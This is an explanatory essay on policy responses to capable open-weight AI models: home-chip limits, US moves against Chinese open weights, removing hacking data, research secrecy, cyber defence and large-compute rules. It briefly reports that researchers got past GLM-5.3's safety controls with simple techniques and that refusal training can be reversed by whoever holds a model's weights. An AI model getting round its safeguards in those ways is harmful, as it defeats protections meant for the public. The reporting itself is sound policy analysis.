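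Plan A estimates that training a frontier model would now take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, training a model as good as today's best would take only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of them after two years. A cap on production would therefore do little unless governments also slowed algorithmic progress, which Plan A tries to do.

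Many of Alexander's readers objected to the redesign. Training AI and drawing video game graphics both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers. One reader concluded that a chip that could do only one of them would have to detect what its owner was doing, which would put a surveillance device in every computer. Nvidia has sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, but miners found ways around the limit.

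Other readers replied that AI chips are already measurably different from gaming cards, because they multiply larger blocks of numbers at once. A law could draw an arbitrary line between them, just as American food regulators tolerate three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. But the gap is not very wide. Someone who helped draft a treaty on AI chips thinks the best consumer cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. Manufacturers would also have a reason to design chips just below the limit. If people trained AI on those chips, officials would have to lower the limit, and each reduction would cover more ordinary computers.

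One reader, who built a home computer from old server parts, would accept controls only on machines too powerful for a normal American wall socket. That socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, enough for one Nvidia H100 and its supporting equipment but not for a newer GB200. This rule would spare nearly every household and is easy to understand, but it would allow more computing each time chips became more energy-efficient.

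Restrictions on home hardware would give governments and chip designers more power over everyone who buys a computer. They would do little to control existing models, which already run on graphics cards that people own. If chips redesigned to meet the restrictions were also bad at running models, more people would have to rent computing from a cloud company instead of running models at home.

### The American debate over open weights

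A government could act earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and so avoid interfering with home computers. The US government considered this in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. But most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government couldn't forbid their release and could only make them harder for Americans to use.

Officials had already considered several ways to do this in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect stop Americans from dealing with them without a licence. The president could also require companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation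 blocked these ideas, but some of those colleagues had left the government by July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, adds that officials then discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

According to this account, OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on national security grounds, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. OpenAI sounded less keen in public. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights.

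Both sides had money at stake. Cheap open models take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia can sell chips whichever model people run. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

The government backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive. In early August it showed companies a voluntary scheme for reviewing new frontier models before release. The scheme covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it restricted open ones after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies they might extend the scheme to open models. Officials could also still restrict Chinese models through trade or procurement rules.

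Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that a ban on weights that anyone can download might be nearly impossible to enforce. Such a ban would probably have affected businesses more than hobbyists. A start-up that rented chips from an American cloud company could have lost access to the Chinese model Kimi, while someone with enough hardware at home could have kept a copy. Alexander thinks an American ban on hosting Chinese models would not work very well, but a Chinese ban on making them would.

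An American ban would therefore have done more to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition than to keep the models away from criminals. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

### Removing dangerous skills before release

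Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

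| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at programming.

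Removing dangerous material from a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute. To add knowledge the model never had, they would have to collect the missing material and train the model on it. For a model as large as Kimi, that training would take far more hardware than almost anyone has at home.

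Moonshot's restraint probably didn't make the world much safer, because attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead. Data removal would work much better if every leading open-weight developer did it, but a developer that refused might attract customers who wanted the extra ability for legitimate security work.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the controls between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but US government testers also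 published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking abilities that month.

A developer could widen access to a model in stages. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that an AI company choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. A model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safe once people have better defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

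When Thinking Machines assessed its Inkling models, it mainly asked whether they would add to the risk from existing open models. This is reasonable for one release, but if every developer asked only this question, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The company accepts that the comparison isn't enough by itself.

Data removal and staged release leave the decision to the developer, and users can do what they like with the weights once they have them. If a government controlled the stages of release, it could keep a model closed indefinitely. Developers of closed models would then have a reason to lobby for standards that no open model could meet.

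### Restricting research

Governments could try to slow the fall in training costs by restricting the publication of better algorithms. One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that limiting giant computing clusters would buy time but might not be enough to prevent extinction if researchers could still communicate freely.

Plan A would do nearly the opposite, making companies publish their research so that everyone could see what they were doing. Regulators would then try to hold back advances that made AI more capable too quickly. A critic on another forum doubts that regulators could do even this, and uses a fictional story to explain why.

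In the story, India's leading AI company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and that the paper leaves out important details. They write to the American regulator, which has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they worried that a data centre in the ocean would harm fish. By the time the regulator makes any progress with India, European developers and two American companies have probably copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so no government wants to start a diplomatic crisis.

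The critic thinks that such rules could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that companies and countries willing to bend them would gain an advantage. Governments would do better to control chips and the machines that make them, because these are physical objects. A ban on publication would be even harder to police, since an inspector can read a published paper, but to enforce secrecy a government would have to know what researchers told one another when they changed jobs or met for a drink.

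At half the present rate of progress, it would take about thirteen years, instead of six and a half, before one H100 could do what 100,000 can do now. Both estimates may be too low. Another participant in the debate over Plan A estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If that is right, most new methods do little for someone training at home, and there is less reason to restrict them.

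Secrecy would favour those who already knew the methods. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep using their own discoveries, and the officials supervising them would learn about these too, but universities and open-weight developers would have to rediscover them. Home users would then wait longer for each new model, even though nobody had restricted their computers.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

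A government that can't stop a capability from reaching home computers can still prepare before it arrives. Developers of stronger models can help people find and repair vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

The clearest example so far is the head start that Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders in April 2026, which helped them find more than 10,000 flaws. Z.ai planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. In one test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because an attack may take longer than a month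 to discover, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

A five-month head start helps only people who install the repairs within those five months. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox.

The head start is also getting shorter. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Lawfare took this to mean that the alliance no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from malicious users.

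In some fields, preparation may not work at all. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can update people's immune systems that quickly. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch for such capabilities and develop ways to restrict them before they spread.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs do serious harm would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average. This is one person's guess, and the essay also argues that open weights could reduce the larger risk of AI taking over, because they speed up safety research and make the public more aware of what AI can do.

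While the strongest model remains restricted, whoever chooses which defenders can use it gains power. At first, Anthropic and OpenAI made this choice. In July the Trump administration began to dictate which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, although a White House official said the government did not approve private companies' releases. The benefits of a model can reach many more people than have access to it. For example, someone who has never used Mythos is safer if their browser's maker has used it to fix the browser.

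### Governing what still needs scale

Even if everyone has a capable model at home, some uses of AI will need an enormous number of chips. A person with a gaming card can run one or two copies of a model, while OpenAI could run millions. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments monitor large deployments, intervene quickly when models cause harm, and require developers to evaluate the largest models they train.

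Deploying a model at large scale takes more than its published weights. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that using a model like Mythos also requires enough chips to run it and software that gives it effective tools. A rule on large deployments could still apply to a company that used an open model to replace thousands of workers, or a political movement that used one to write to every voter.

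Regulating giant data centres would miss many individual criminals. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and asked models to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11, and the network lacked the active defenders that a real company might have. But if a future open model could finish the attack at GLM-5.2's price, a criminal could make more than 200 attempts for $10,000, using too little computing power for a regulator of giant data centres to notice.

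Rules limited to large deployments would constrain the companies and states with the most compute without restricting home users. Their main weakness is that the government doing the monitoring may also be one of the largest users. If it exempted its own data centres, as the EU exempts purely military systems from its AI Act, the rules would constrain companies but not the state.

### Who would hold the controls?

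The responses differ at least as much in whom they make powerful as in how much harm they prevent.

| Response | Harm it could prevent | Intrusion | Who would hold the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict home chips | Secret training on many linked home computers | High for anyone who buys a computer | Governments and chip designers |
| Restrict open weights | Misuse of future models, if China takes part | Low in homes, but costly for businesses that use open models | Governments, with closed developers gaining customers |
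| Remove dangerous training data | Some misuse, if all the leading open developers do it | Very low | Open-weight developers |
| Restrict research | Cheap training of dangerous models, for a few years | High for researchers | Governments and the companies that already know the methods |
| Prepare defences | Attacks that people can block in time | Low | Whoever decides which defenders get early access |
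| Govern only large-scale compute | Harm that needs huge training runs or deployments | Low for home users | Governments, mainly over the largest companies |

Better defences and rules for large-scale compute work well together because defences can deal with many small attackers, while the rules apply to the few organisations that could dominate everyone else. Both remain useful after people have downloaded a model, and neither gives a government a reason to inspect a home computer.

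A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would need stronger controls, because a few copies might be enough to cause a disaster and defences might come too late. The best time to act would be before anyone published the weights. The United States and China would both have to agree to block its release, since their companies release nearly all the leading open-weight models. If the agreement covered only models with that ability, people could still run almost everything else at home. But someone would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to include, and both governments would be tempted to add models they disliked for other reasons.
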